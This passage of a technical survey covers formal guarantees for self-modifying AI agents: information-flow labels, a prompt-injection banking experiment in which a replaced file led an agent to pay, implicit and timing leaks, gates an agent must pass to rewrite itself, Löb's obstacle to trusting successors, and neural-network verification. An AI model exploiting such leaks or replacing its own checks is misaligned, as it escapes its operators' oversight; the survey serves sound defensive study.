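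where the left-hand side is the amount of information that E reveals about S. The researcher can reveal no more than it received, however many pages it requests.

This limits how much information can leak, but not how important that information is. With k = 100, up to 800 bits can leave, which is enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. The bound also fails if the private agent can signal in other ways, such as through the timing of its letters. L3M provides the separate grants for this arrangement but does not yet enforce the limit.

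### Following information through a program

A capability token controls whether a program may use the network, but not which information the program sends. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) addresses this with LLMbda, a lambda calculus for agents in which every value carries a label. In the paper's main examples, a value can be secret, untrusted, both or neither. A result computed from a secret is also secret, so a tool such as `send_email` can reject it.

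Tracking labels is harder than it sounds, because a program can leak a secret without copying it. The following program, in the style of Python, starts with a secret bank balance:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send(stranger, "rich")
```

Suppose a system marks a variable as secret only when an assignment depends on a secret. If the balance is 5,000, line 3 changes `tmp` and marks it secret. Line 4 then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and unmarked, and the message goes out. If the balance is 500, line 3 does nothing, line 4 makes `rich` false, and no message goes out. The stranger learns whether the balance exceeds 1,000, although the system never detected a secret value leaving. Garby and colleagues found this kind of leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence for AI agents.

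Variables in LLMbda don't change after they receive a value, but the agent's conversation with the language model does. The interpreter therefore stops any program that tries to add a message to a public conversation when the decision to send it depends on a secret. Similarly, if the choice of function depends on a secret, everything the function returns is secret.

These rules enforce noninterference. In its simplest form, this means that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets produce the same public results. A language model's replies are partly random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the results instead. They also have to allow for programs that never finish or that stop at a failed check.

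Let μ and ν give the probability of each public result in the two cases. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of no result. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose a program answers "yes" with probability 0.6 for one secret and otherwise gives no result, while for another secret it answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3. Taking ω = 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" gives a total of 0.9, so the definition allows this pair. It does not allow a program that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other, since ω would add up to 1.8. If both runs always produce a result, μ and ν must be equal.

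The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including code that the model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean. The interpreter that runs the agent is also a Lean function, which they proved faithful to the calculus. The proof treats the language model as a source of random replies, so it does not assume that the model behaves well. The code that contacts the model over the network still has to be trusted.

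Real tasks sometimes need an exception, such as when an agent sorts an untrusted email into one of four categories and uses the category in a trusted reply. LLMbda's `endorse` operation allows this by marking the category as trusted. The email's author can then influence the reply by at most two bits, because there are only four categories. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to reveal secrets.

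Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on simulated banking tasks, some containing planted instructions. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the agent's plan would never include the action the attacker wanted, so these combinations did little to test the labels. Both successful attacks were among the 423 runs in the other third.

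In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent endorsed the contents and paid. Forbidding endorsement blocks such attacks but also prevents some legitimate work. With one of the models, the agent succeeded in 30 of 48 runs without attacks, down from 36. The noninterference theorem doesn't prevent the agent from endorsing too freely.

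The bank in these tests was a simulation written in LLMbda. The calculus doesn't yet model real outside tools. L3M works with actual files, Git repositories and networks, but its theorems about information are weaker.

### Type safety and termination

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) uses a typed lambda calculus to describe how an agent's parts fit together. The calculus has terms for language model calls, tool calls, memory, and a loop that runs at most n times. Liu proved two main properties in 1,519 lines of Coq, with no unproved steps. Type safety means that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the expected type or stops at a check its designer included. Termination means that the loop always ends if every model and tool call does.

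That proviso is strong. The Coq proof assumes that every call returns an answer, but real services time out and refuse requests. The proof also covers only models that always give the same reply to the same input.

The paper's stated limit on the number of rounds is wrong for some well-typed agents. Liu claims that a loop with limit n goes through at most n rounds, but the argument assumes that each round starts at most one more. The types don't enforce this. Let s stand for "run the loop again with a lower limit", and consider the loop body

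λs. λx. s (s (model x)).

Each round calls the model once and then starts two more loops with limit n − 1. The computation still ends, but it takes 2ⁿ − 1 rounds. At one cent per call, n = 20 would cost over $10,000, whereas the paper's cost formula gives $0.20. The usual agent loop continues at most once per round, so the limit on rounds holds there.

Neither of the two proved properties limits an agent's authority. In this calculus, a tool that deletes every file and one that returns the time can have the same type, so both pass the type check.

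Liu also found that much of an agent's behaviour is defined outside its configuration file. Of 50 settings that an automatic check reported as missing, 23 were in the accompanying Python code or environment settings. A proof about the configuration file alone would not cover changes an agent makes to that code or those environment settings.

### Whether the calculi cover self-modification

λ_A has no operation by which an agent changes its own program. A harness could type-check each new configuration before running it, and type safety would then hold for every version. But the new version could still call more dangerous tools than the old one.

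LLMbda covers more because its noninterference theorem applies, without further proof, to new functions that an agent writes and runs. The theorem therefore still applies when the agent changes its tools and plans. The interpreter's rules stay fixed, and the theorem would no longer apply if an agent could replace the rule for function application with one that dropped the labels.

Combining LLMbda with Amin's gate would not solve this automatically. LLMbda blocks a forbidden information flow by making the program fail, and a conservative extension may turn failures into successes. The gate's policy would therefore have to list failed label checks among the failures that a new rule must preserve, and compare the labels on results as well as their values.

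## Replacing the proof checker itself

Every gate described so far relies on a proof checker that the agent cannot change. An agent might have good reasons to change it, since a faster checker would get through more proposals and one that accepted larger steps would allow shorter proofs. But a checker that accepts even one proof of False will let any change through, so the agent has to prove something about the new checker before installing it. Usually, it cannot prove the most natural property, that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

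### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that can replace almost all of its own software. It starts with a solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. A rewrite can replace either of them, including the code that checks proofs. The agent cannot change only a few values that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

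The searcher starts with six groups of axioms:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Rewards:** what each instruction and output costs, and which inputs count as reward.
- **Environment:** whatever the designer knows about how the world responds.
- **General mathematics:** arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- **Initial state:** the contents of memory at the start, including the initial software.
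- **Utility:** the goal, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher runs many small programs that try to build proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the observed contents of memory, so an incorrect step cannot enter. The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem, which in simplified notation is

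u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

Here u is expected utility and t is slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. The machine then hands control to the new program.

The right-hand side includes the utility of any better rewrite the machine would find later, because a machine that does not switch continues searching. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, receives no reward now, and could receive at most 1 unit of reward per step by pressing a lever. A proposed rewrite would start pressing after 50 steps and receive 950 units. The searcher must also prove that continuing to search would yield less than 950. It could do this if the axioms imply that finding any other rewrite takes at least 100 more steps, since the machine could then receive at most 900.

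Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that running it has higher utility than waiting for a different one. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak because consistent axioms can still be false. If the environment axioms describe a lever that doesn't exist, the machine can prove that a useless rewrite is the best one available.

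The search is also very slow, because each proof-building program gets a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine can in principle replace the search procedure with a better one, but it has to find the first useful proof with the original.

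### Trying to build one

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system that runs programs translated from Scheme and lets them inspect and change their own code, variables and pending function calls while running. He considered this part of the problem solved. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives a program about 50 million chances per second to examine itself.

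Reasoning about what it finds is harder. Automated provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change, but a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it reasons about, and reading memory can change it. Sleight normally pauses a process while another inspects it. As a similar precaution, Schmidhuber's design does not turn a piece of memory into a theorem if reading that piece might alter it.

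Steunebrink also rejected the infinite tower of interpreters, arguing that if every interpreter gets its meaning from the one above it, the meaning of the whole is circular or has no foundation. Sleight instead has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. Going up a level takes a state off the stack, and coming down puts one back. This design suits a machine that has to prove things about itself, because the hardware axioms have to describe a bottom layer.

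At the time of the interview, Steunebrink was still working on a description of Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight runs. He said the rules were extremely simple, but that Löb's theorem might still be an obstacle. Nobody appears to have completed a Gödel machine since.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Let T be the theory that the agent's checker implements, and assume that T includes basic arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and checking it is a computation. Write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. To rely on everything that T proves, the agent would like T to prove

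□φ → φ

for every φ. This looks harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes it. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □φ → φ only if T already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add ¬φ ("not φ") to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
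2. If the enlarged theory contained a contradiction, T could prove φ by contradiction. So if T does not prove φ, the enlarged theory is consistent. The enlarged theory can carry out this argument itself, and it has already proved ¬□φ, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent. Adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

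Now suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same T. Before doing so, it must prove that every action a the successor takes is safe. From the successor's code, it can prove

the successor takes a → □Safe(a).

The agent still needs T to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a), meaning that if T proves action a is safe, then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. For example, suppose a is deleting a company's backups and T proves that a is unsafe. If T also proved □Safe(a) → Safe(a), it would prove that T does not prove Safe(a). Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

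The successor is no less trustworthy than the agent. The agent relies on T each time it acts, but it doesn't have to prove that T is reliable until it approves another agent that uses T. It could instead check the successor's possible actions one by one, but then it would have to do the successor's thinking in advance. In a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, Kumar points out that an agent can reason about a more capable one only in the abstract, so case-by-case checking is unlikely to work where it is most needed.

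The Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is useful. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they trigger are real improvements, and to show that in general, the machine needs □φ → φ. It could avoid the problem if the faster subroutine helped in another way, such as by leaving more time for the solver. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot itself prove.

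Despite Löb's theorem, an agent can often approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because its own theory can prove that everything the weaker one proves is true. But if each agent in a series has to choose a weaker theory than its own, the later ones may be unable to prove much.

### A new checker that proves nothing new

An agent can avoid the obstacle by proving only that the old checker could also have reached the new checker's conclusions, without proving that those conclusions are true. The theorem prover Milawa works this way. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes its kernel, which is 1,700 lines of Lisp and starts with a proof checker that accepts only small, basic steps. The kernel has commands for defining functions and proving theorems, and a `switch` command that installs a new checker.

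The new checker has to be a function defined in Milawa's own logic, so that Milawa can prove theorems about it. Before the switch, the user must prove the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

if the new checker accepts something as a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.

Both halves of this statement are about whether proofs exist, not whether φ is true, so the user never has to prove □φ → φ.

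Here is how one new kind of step gets in. From "A or B", the original checker needs two more steps to reach "B or A":

1. A or B (given)
2. not A, or A (a basic rule)
3. B or A (by the cut rule, from lines 1 and 2)

The second checker accepts the move from line 1 to line 3 directly. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that expands every such move into the full derivation, and proved that the original checker always accepts the result. The function never has to run while the new checker is in use, because the fidelity claim only requires that a full proof exists.

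Milawa repeats the process until it reaches an eleventh checker, which is a complete theorem prover. *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) puts the original checker at 100 functions and the theorem prover at 2,000. To measure the benefit, Davis and Myreen wrote out the proof that Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions is correct, once for each checker. Proof sizes are in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

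| Checker | Main addition | Size of the proof | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Basic rules of logic | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Simplification with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

Checking the same theorem took almost nine hours with the second checker and less than three minutes with the last. With the original checker, building the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

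The first switch was the least certain to succeed because its fidelity proof could use only the original steps. That proof contains 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Proving the fidelity of the whole theorem prover using only those steps was infeasible, so Davis used intermediate checkers, each just powerful enough to justify the next. The proofs for all the switches contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes.

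Containment is the reverse of conservative extension, Amin's policy for the application rule. Under containment, a new checker may lose old results but must not add any, because a single false theorem would defeat the gate. As Davis and Myreen note, a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe. But an agent that installed it could never prove another change unless it had already proved the fidelity claim for another checker and could switch to that one.

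Even after several switches, the fidelity claim compares the new checker with the original, so small differences can't accumulate from one checker to the next and the theory can't grow. An agent that needs a new axiom has to get it some other way.

### What containment takes for granted

Containment extends trust in the first checker to later ones but does not justify that trust. In *Milawa*, Davis describes a chain in which people check the first program the way mathematicians check each other's work, the first program verifies the second, and so on. If the first checker has a fault that lets it accept False, it will also accept a fidelity claim for a checker that approves everything. Repairing the fault later would not remove the bad checker, so the gate's owner would have to go back to the repaired original and recheck the proof behind every switch.

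A faultless checker can still approve a bad replacement if its theory is false. Adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T gives a theory that is still consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot refute the axiom. But the new theory proves that every statement has a proof, so it also proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts anything. The original checker's theory must therefore be right about which proofs exist, and consistency alone does not ensure this.

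Davis and Myreen dealt with both problems by verifying the first checker from outside, in the HOL4 theorem prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the runtime executes the source code correctly. The runtime is Jitawa, a Lisp runtime they built for this purpose, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Jitawa had to compile functions while running, because each new checker arrives as a function and must then process gigabytes of proofs. An earlier verified Lisp interpreter was far too slow and could not address enough memory.

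The three results combine into a theorem that Milawa, when run on Jitawa, proves only statements that are true in its logic, however anyone uses the `switch` command. The theorem covers checkers that nobody has written yet, which is what a self-modifying agent needs. It doesn't cover the 200-line C program that allocates memory for Jitawa, and it assumes that HOL4 is sound and that the processor behaves like its HOL4 model. Gödel's theorem is no obstacle because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

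The Milawa project is the best evidence that an agent could safely replace its own checker, but it required a specially built logic, prover and runtime. Its logic is also much simpler than Lean's.

### Assuming a stronger theory

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, proves statements of the form □φ → φ with the help of an added assumption. The paper uses higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4, and this logic is based on a typed lambda calculus. Within the HOL that HOL4 uses, called outer HOL, the paper describes a copy called inner HOL. In the paper's theorems, □φ means that φ is provable in inner HOL, but the theorems are proved in outer HOL.

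The extra assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach from below. The set of all subsets of a smaller set is still smaller, and so is any union of smaller sets if there are fewer of them than the cardinal itself. Such a large collection has room for a model of inner HOL, which supplies a set for every type and a value for every term. The argument then has two steps:

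1. Everything that inner HOL proves is true in the model.
2. If φ is true in the model, then φ is true in outer HOL.

An earlier soundness theorem establishes step 1. For step 2, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a particular φ and proves that each function and type in it has the same meaning inside and outside the model.

The method also works for false statements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that v is not equal to t + 1, and let φ be "Safe(t, 3) for every t". This is false, because t could be 2, and 3 = 2 + 1. The program can still prove □φ → φ, and since φ is false, it follows that inner HOL does not prove φ. Outer HOL has then proved that inner HOL is consistent, which it could not do without an extra assumption.

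One such assumption supports only one layer of trust, because proofs in inner HOL cannot use it. If a successor's proofs need one inaccessible cardinal, the agent that approves the successor needs two. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that some form of this increase is unavoidable, since the outer theory always needs stronger assumptions than the inner one.

They then found a way to give every version of a self-replacing system the same requirement. Now let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last (with a basic condition on size when t is 0). Every version may install a new version v only with a proof that

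for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar show that if such a proof exists, then C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Suppose the initial version must stay safe for three updates, and assume C(3). Its first replacement came with the required proof, so it is safe for two updates. To produce that proof, the proposer could use the same argument one step down, with C(2) and one update remaining after the next replacement. The index of C and the number of updates left both fall by one at each replacement, so every version can use the same rule in a sequence of any finite length.

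To cover every length at once, whoever verifies the initial version must assume C(t) for every t. That would hold if there were a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still. Unless the usual axioms of set theory are inconsistent, they cannot prove that any of these cardinals exist, but Fallenstein and Kumar say that set theorists quite often assume they do. For someone operating an agent, the risk that this assumption is wrong is probably much smaller than the risk of a mistake in Safe.

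Allen and colleagues had already used levels to avoid circular trust in the Nuprl prover. They gave it a rule that infers φ from a proof that φ is provable. Each use of the rule has a level number, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

Fallenstein and Kumar built the tools for proving these theorems but left a working self-modifying system for later. They also suggested a version of HOL that would accept a new checker if given a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. The new checker could then prove theorems that the old one could not, whereas Milawa's fidelity claim rules this out.

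### A theory that gains new axioms

Proofs in a stronger theory can also justify additions to a weaker one. The *climber* package on Reservoir, the public index of Lean projects, is a companion to Amin's tower. It starts with a small theory T₀ and lets a proposer add axioms, each with a Lean proof that it is true. The package also includes a Lean proof that no series of such additions can lead to a false theorem.

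T₀ is a basic logic of implication and falsehood. Like the basic typed lambda calculus, it is too weak to prove Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, although the law is true in ordinary logic. The package proves this weakness with three truth values, 0, ½ and 1. The value of A → B is 1 if A is at most B, and otherwise it is the value of B. Everything that T₀ proves always has the value 1. Now let P be ½ and Q be 0:

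- P → Q is 0.
- (P → Q) → P is 0 → ½, which is 1.
- ((P → Q) → P) → P is 1 → ½, which is ½.

Peirce's law therefore has no proof in T₀. Lean can prove that the law is true, so the gate admits it as an axiom, and the extended theory proves more than T₀.

Another extension adds the axiom prov φ → φ for every φ, where prov φ means that T₀ proves φ. The certificate is Lean's proof that everything T₀ proves is true. When φ is False, the axiom is prov False → False, which means that T₀ is consistent. The extended theory therefore proves that T₀ is consistent. It doesn't prove its own consistency, so this doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

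The package also proves that T₀ cannot prove prov False → False. T₀ has no rules about prov, so it treats prov False as an arbitrary statement like P, and it cannot prove P → False either. The result resembles Gödel's theorem but doesn't follow from it, because T₀ lacks the arithmetic that the theorem requires.

Reservoir's description of the project calls it a "propositional, one-rung skeleton". Its prov always refers to T₀, so the extended theory cannot express its own consistency. Adding another step would require giving prov a level number, which the description estimates at about 50 lines of changes, and proving soundness for each level. The full hierarchy that inspired the project would need more work.

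A language model can act as the proposer, writing each axiom and its certificate, with one more attempt if Lean rejects the first. Typical runs add Peirce's law and double-negation elimination, the rule that "not not φ" implies φ. These runs show that the gate works, but it can accept redundant axioms because it checks only whether an axiom is true, not whether it is useful. Once T₀ has Peirce's law, it can already prove every statement that is true by propositional logic alone, including double-negation elimination.

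The theory can gain only axioms proved true in Lean, and the program that checks the certificates never changes.

### Gates that guard other gates

In Amin's tower, an agent can change a gate's policy only through the gate one level up. Suppose the gate between levels 0 and 1 requires conservative extension, and the agent wants to change that requirement. It must submit the new policy to the gate between levels 1 and 2. If that gate requires proof that the new policy still admits only conservative extensions of the base rule, the guarantee still holds after the change. The agent could then try to relax the upper gate, but that change would have to pass through the gate above it.

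This arrangement doesn't need a top level, because a program that has run for a finite time has changed only finitely many policies, and some gate above them still has its initial policy. If the initial policies at every level are sound, no unsound policy can ever be installed.

The tower doesn't remove Löb's obstacle, though, because Lean's kernel checks the certificates at every level. The agent can change what a gate requires it to prove, but not what counts as a proof. To replace Lean's kernel through a higher gate, the agent would still have to prove something about the new kernel, and its options would again be containment or a stronger theory. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions, along with which systems and gates can never work together. Löb's theorem already gives one answer to the second question. If a gate requires a proof in T that everything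 a successor proves in T is true, no consistent successor that uses all of T can pass.

### Keeping one checker

The remaining option is never to let the agent replace its checker. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple version for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The system installs an update only with a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement. It also compares the code to confirm that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either unchanged or removed. Someone outside the system has to establish once that the checker is sound and that its logic proves only true statements. After that, no version has to prove anything about its successor's checker, because comparing the code is enough.

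Even a fixed checker cannot have a complete guarantee in its own logic. Suppose a live gate reads proposals as they arrive and checks their Lean proofs. Proving in Lean that this gate never admits a bad rule would require □φ → φ (if Lean proves φ, then φ is true), where φ is "the doubling wrapper is a conservative extension". Lean can prove that φ is false, so it could then prove that it does not prove φ, and therefore that it is consistent. Amin's Theorem 1 avoids the problem because each approval already contains its proof. The designer of a live gate could require certificates in a weaker logic that Lean can prove sound, or accept Lean's soundness as an assumption.

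A fixed checker seems the best choice for most self-modifying agents. The agent can still change its tools, its harness and its application rule. The main drawback is that every proof must use steps that the fixed checker accepts, and Milawa shows how large such proofs can become when the steps are very small. If that becomes a serious problem, the owner can install a more powerful checker by hand, after requiring the same fidelity proof that Milawa does.

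## Proving properties of the learned parts

An agent that never replaces its proof checker can still retrain the language model inside it. The proofs described so far concern code, where each line has a definite meaning that a proof can use. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and usually nobody can tell what any one of them does. Designers can still obtain some guarantees, which differ in how they survive retraining:

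| Guarantee | Example | After the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| A contract on the model's outputs | The amount the model chooses never exceeds the remaining budget | It still holds |
| A property of particular weights over a set of inputs | A classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of an image | It needs a new proof |
| Correct training code | The program computes gradients correctly | It still holds, but it does not limit what the model learns |
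| A statistical bound | The new version scores higher on average, with at most a 5% chance of error | It needs new evidence |

### Contracts that hold for any weights

Suppose the agent with the spending limit L lets a language model choose how much to pay. To prove that the model always names an affordable amount, someone would have to analyse all its weights. It is much easier to check each answer:

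```
(define (choose-cost b L tries)
  (if (= tries 0)
      0
      (let ((c (ask-model b L)))
        (if (and (natural? c) (<= c (- L b)))
            c
            (choose-cost b L (- tries 1))))))
```

This routine returns a value c, which is either an amount that passed the test or 0. If b ≤ L, then c ≤ L − b in both cases, so the new total b + c is at most L. The argument does not depend on the weights, so it holds after any amount of retraining.

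Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, turned this pattern into a method for building agents that improve themselves. Each call to a model has a contract, a maximum number of attempts (five in their experiments) and a fallback, which is ordinary code that meets the contract without the model. When an answer fails the check, the model gets another attempt and a list of the conditions it broke. The method has four stages:

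1. **Ideation.** A language model called the planner proposes guarded model calls for the task, each with its own contract and fallback.
2. **Search.** The planner writes an agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent may use models only through the guarded calls.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove that every fallback meets its contract and that the whole agent meets the user's specification, for all inputs and all weights. If it fails, the planner sees the errors and tries again.
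4. **Learning.** Training adjusts the weights to raise the agent's score and to make the model's answers pass the checks more often.

Because the third stage covers all possible weights, nothing that happens in the fourth can invalidate the proof. One of the paper's examples shows how this works. The task is to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data, for x ≥ 0. The specification requires the agent's formula to be at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. One candidate was ax + b, with small neural networks choosing a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected it, since the networks might choose 0 for both. Another candidate was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. This one has a proof:

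- If x ≤ 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d ≥ x^0.8.
- If x ≥ 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d ≥ x^0.5 = √x.
- Multiplying by a cannot lower the result, because a ≥ 1.

Training then settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the right formula.

Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the best existing method on several benchmarks. A violation is an output that breaks the specification, such as an edit to a program that the agent was only supposed to annotate.

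| Task | SEVerA's success rate | Best existing method | Violations by that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating Dafny programs so that they verify (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 86.9% | 4.0% |
| The same task on a larger set (DafnyBench) | 89.1% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Customer service for a shop (τ²-bench) | 53.6% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Customer service for an airline (τ²-bench) | 52.6% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Writing formulas for school maths problems (GSM-Symbolic) | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% |

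SEVerA had no violations on any of these tasks because the agent is designed to run the check before it uses an answer. More surprisingly, the constraints also seemed to improve performance. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search without the constraints, the airline agent succeeded on 44.7% of tasks instead of 52.6% and broke the airline's rules on 25.5%. They argue that blocking shortcuts pushes the planner towards better programs. The fallbacks can't explain the gains, because a fallback alone solved at most 5.4% of tasks on every benchmark except DafnyBench, where some programs already verified without annotations.

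The test sets were small, though. The airline benchmark has 38 tasks left after training tasks and examples are set aside, so the difference between 44.7% and 52.6% is three tasks. Little evidence so far supports retraining a language model under a contract, either. Banerjee and colleagues did this only for the maths problems, where it raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 31 out of 47.

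### What an output contract cannot express

A contract on a model call has to be a formula without "for all" or "there exists", built from functions that a computer can evaluate on that call's inputs and output. It can require an answer to be a valid formula or a payment to fit the budget. It can't require the model to give the same answer to every rewording of a question, because to check this, the agent would have to compare answers that the model never gave.

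A trusted checker can get around this in some cases. For example, a contract could run Dafny's verifier on a program the model wrote to establish a property of the program for all inputs. But the fallback has to satisfy the contract too. In the annotation tasks, the contract required only that the output be a well-formed program and leave the original code intact, so the fallback could return the program unchanged. If the contract had also required the annotated program to verify, the fallback would have had to find the annotations itself, making the model unnecessary. Whether the annotations worked therefore counted toward the score instead.

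Output contracts are best at ruling out forbidden actions when a safe alternative exists, such as paying nothing. SEVerA's contracts also don't cover resource use, so an agent could meet its specification and still make far too many model calls. The trusted base includes the user's checkers, the stated properties of library functions, and the translator from verified Dafny to Python.

### Working out a network's range by hand

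A neural network verifier analyses fixed weights and tries to prove that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output, whereas a guard examines outputs as they appear. A gate could use a verifier to check a weight update before the agent installs it.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the safety property is y > 0. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

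1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7].
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7], from 0.9 − 0.6 and 1.1 − 0.4.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. y lies in [1.3 − 0.7, 1.7 − 0.3], which is [0.6, 1.4].

This proves that y is positive. The true range is narrower, because y simplifies to 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x₁. For y to equal 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second.

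Suppose that retraining changes the second output weight from −1 to −2. The output becomes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.9], so the network is still safe. But interval arithmetic gives [1.3 − 1.4, 1.7 − 0.6] = [−0.1, 1.1]. This method can no longer certify the network, so a gate that relied on it would refuse a safe update.

This update does have a proof, unlike some of the harmless programs that Rice's theorem forces a gate to refuse. One way to find it is to cut the range of x₁ into four strips, each 0.05 wide, and repeat the calculation on each strip. The lower bounds on y are then 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, all positive. The proposer could submit the list of strips as a certificate, and the gate would only have to redo simple arithmetic.

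Another way is to track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes CROWN, a widely used method of this kind. Here it would carry the expression −x₁ + 3x₂ through to the end and get the exact range.

CROWN loses precision when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line matches it on both sides. If the input z lies in [−1, 1], CROWN uses the upper bound ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0 although the true value is 0. A verifier that needs a definite answer can treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, but n such neurons may require 2ⁿ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network.

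Errors in the bounds also grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested networks with 256 neurons per layer that recognise handwritten digits. When they used plain intervals for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The looser bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose would prove very little.

### How large a network can be

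The property usually proved is local robustness, which means a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. Verifiers also prove limits on the outputs of networks that control physical systems, such as ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Research groups compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams worked on 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with splitting into cases, came first. Under the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one and gets nothing if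 it runs out of time.

The 2026 benchmarks ranged from ACAS Xu to vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each question covers only a small set of inputs, and the tools may leave many questions unanswered, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean that they can prove much about it.

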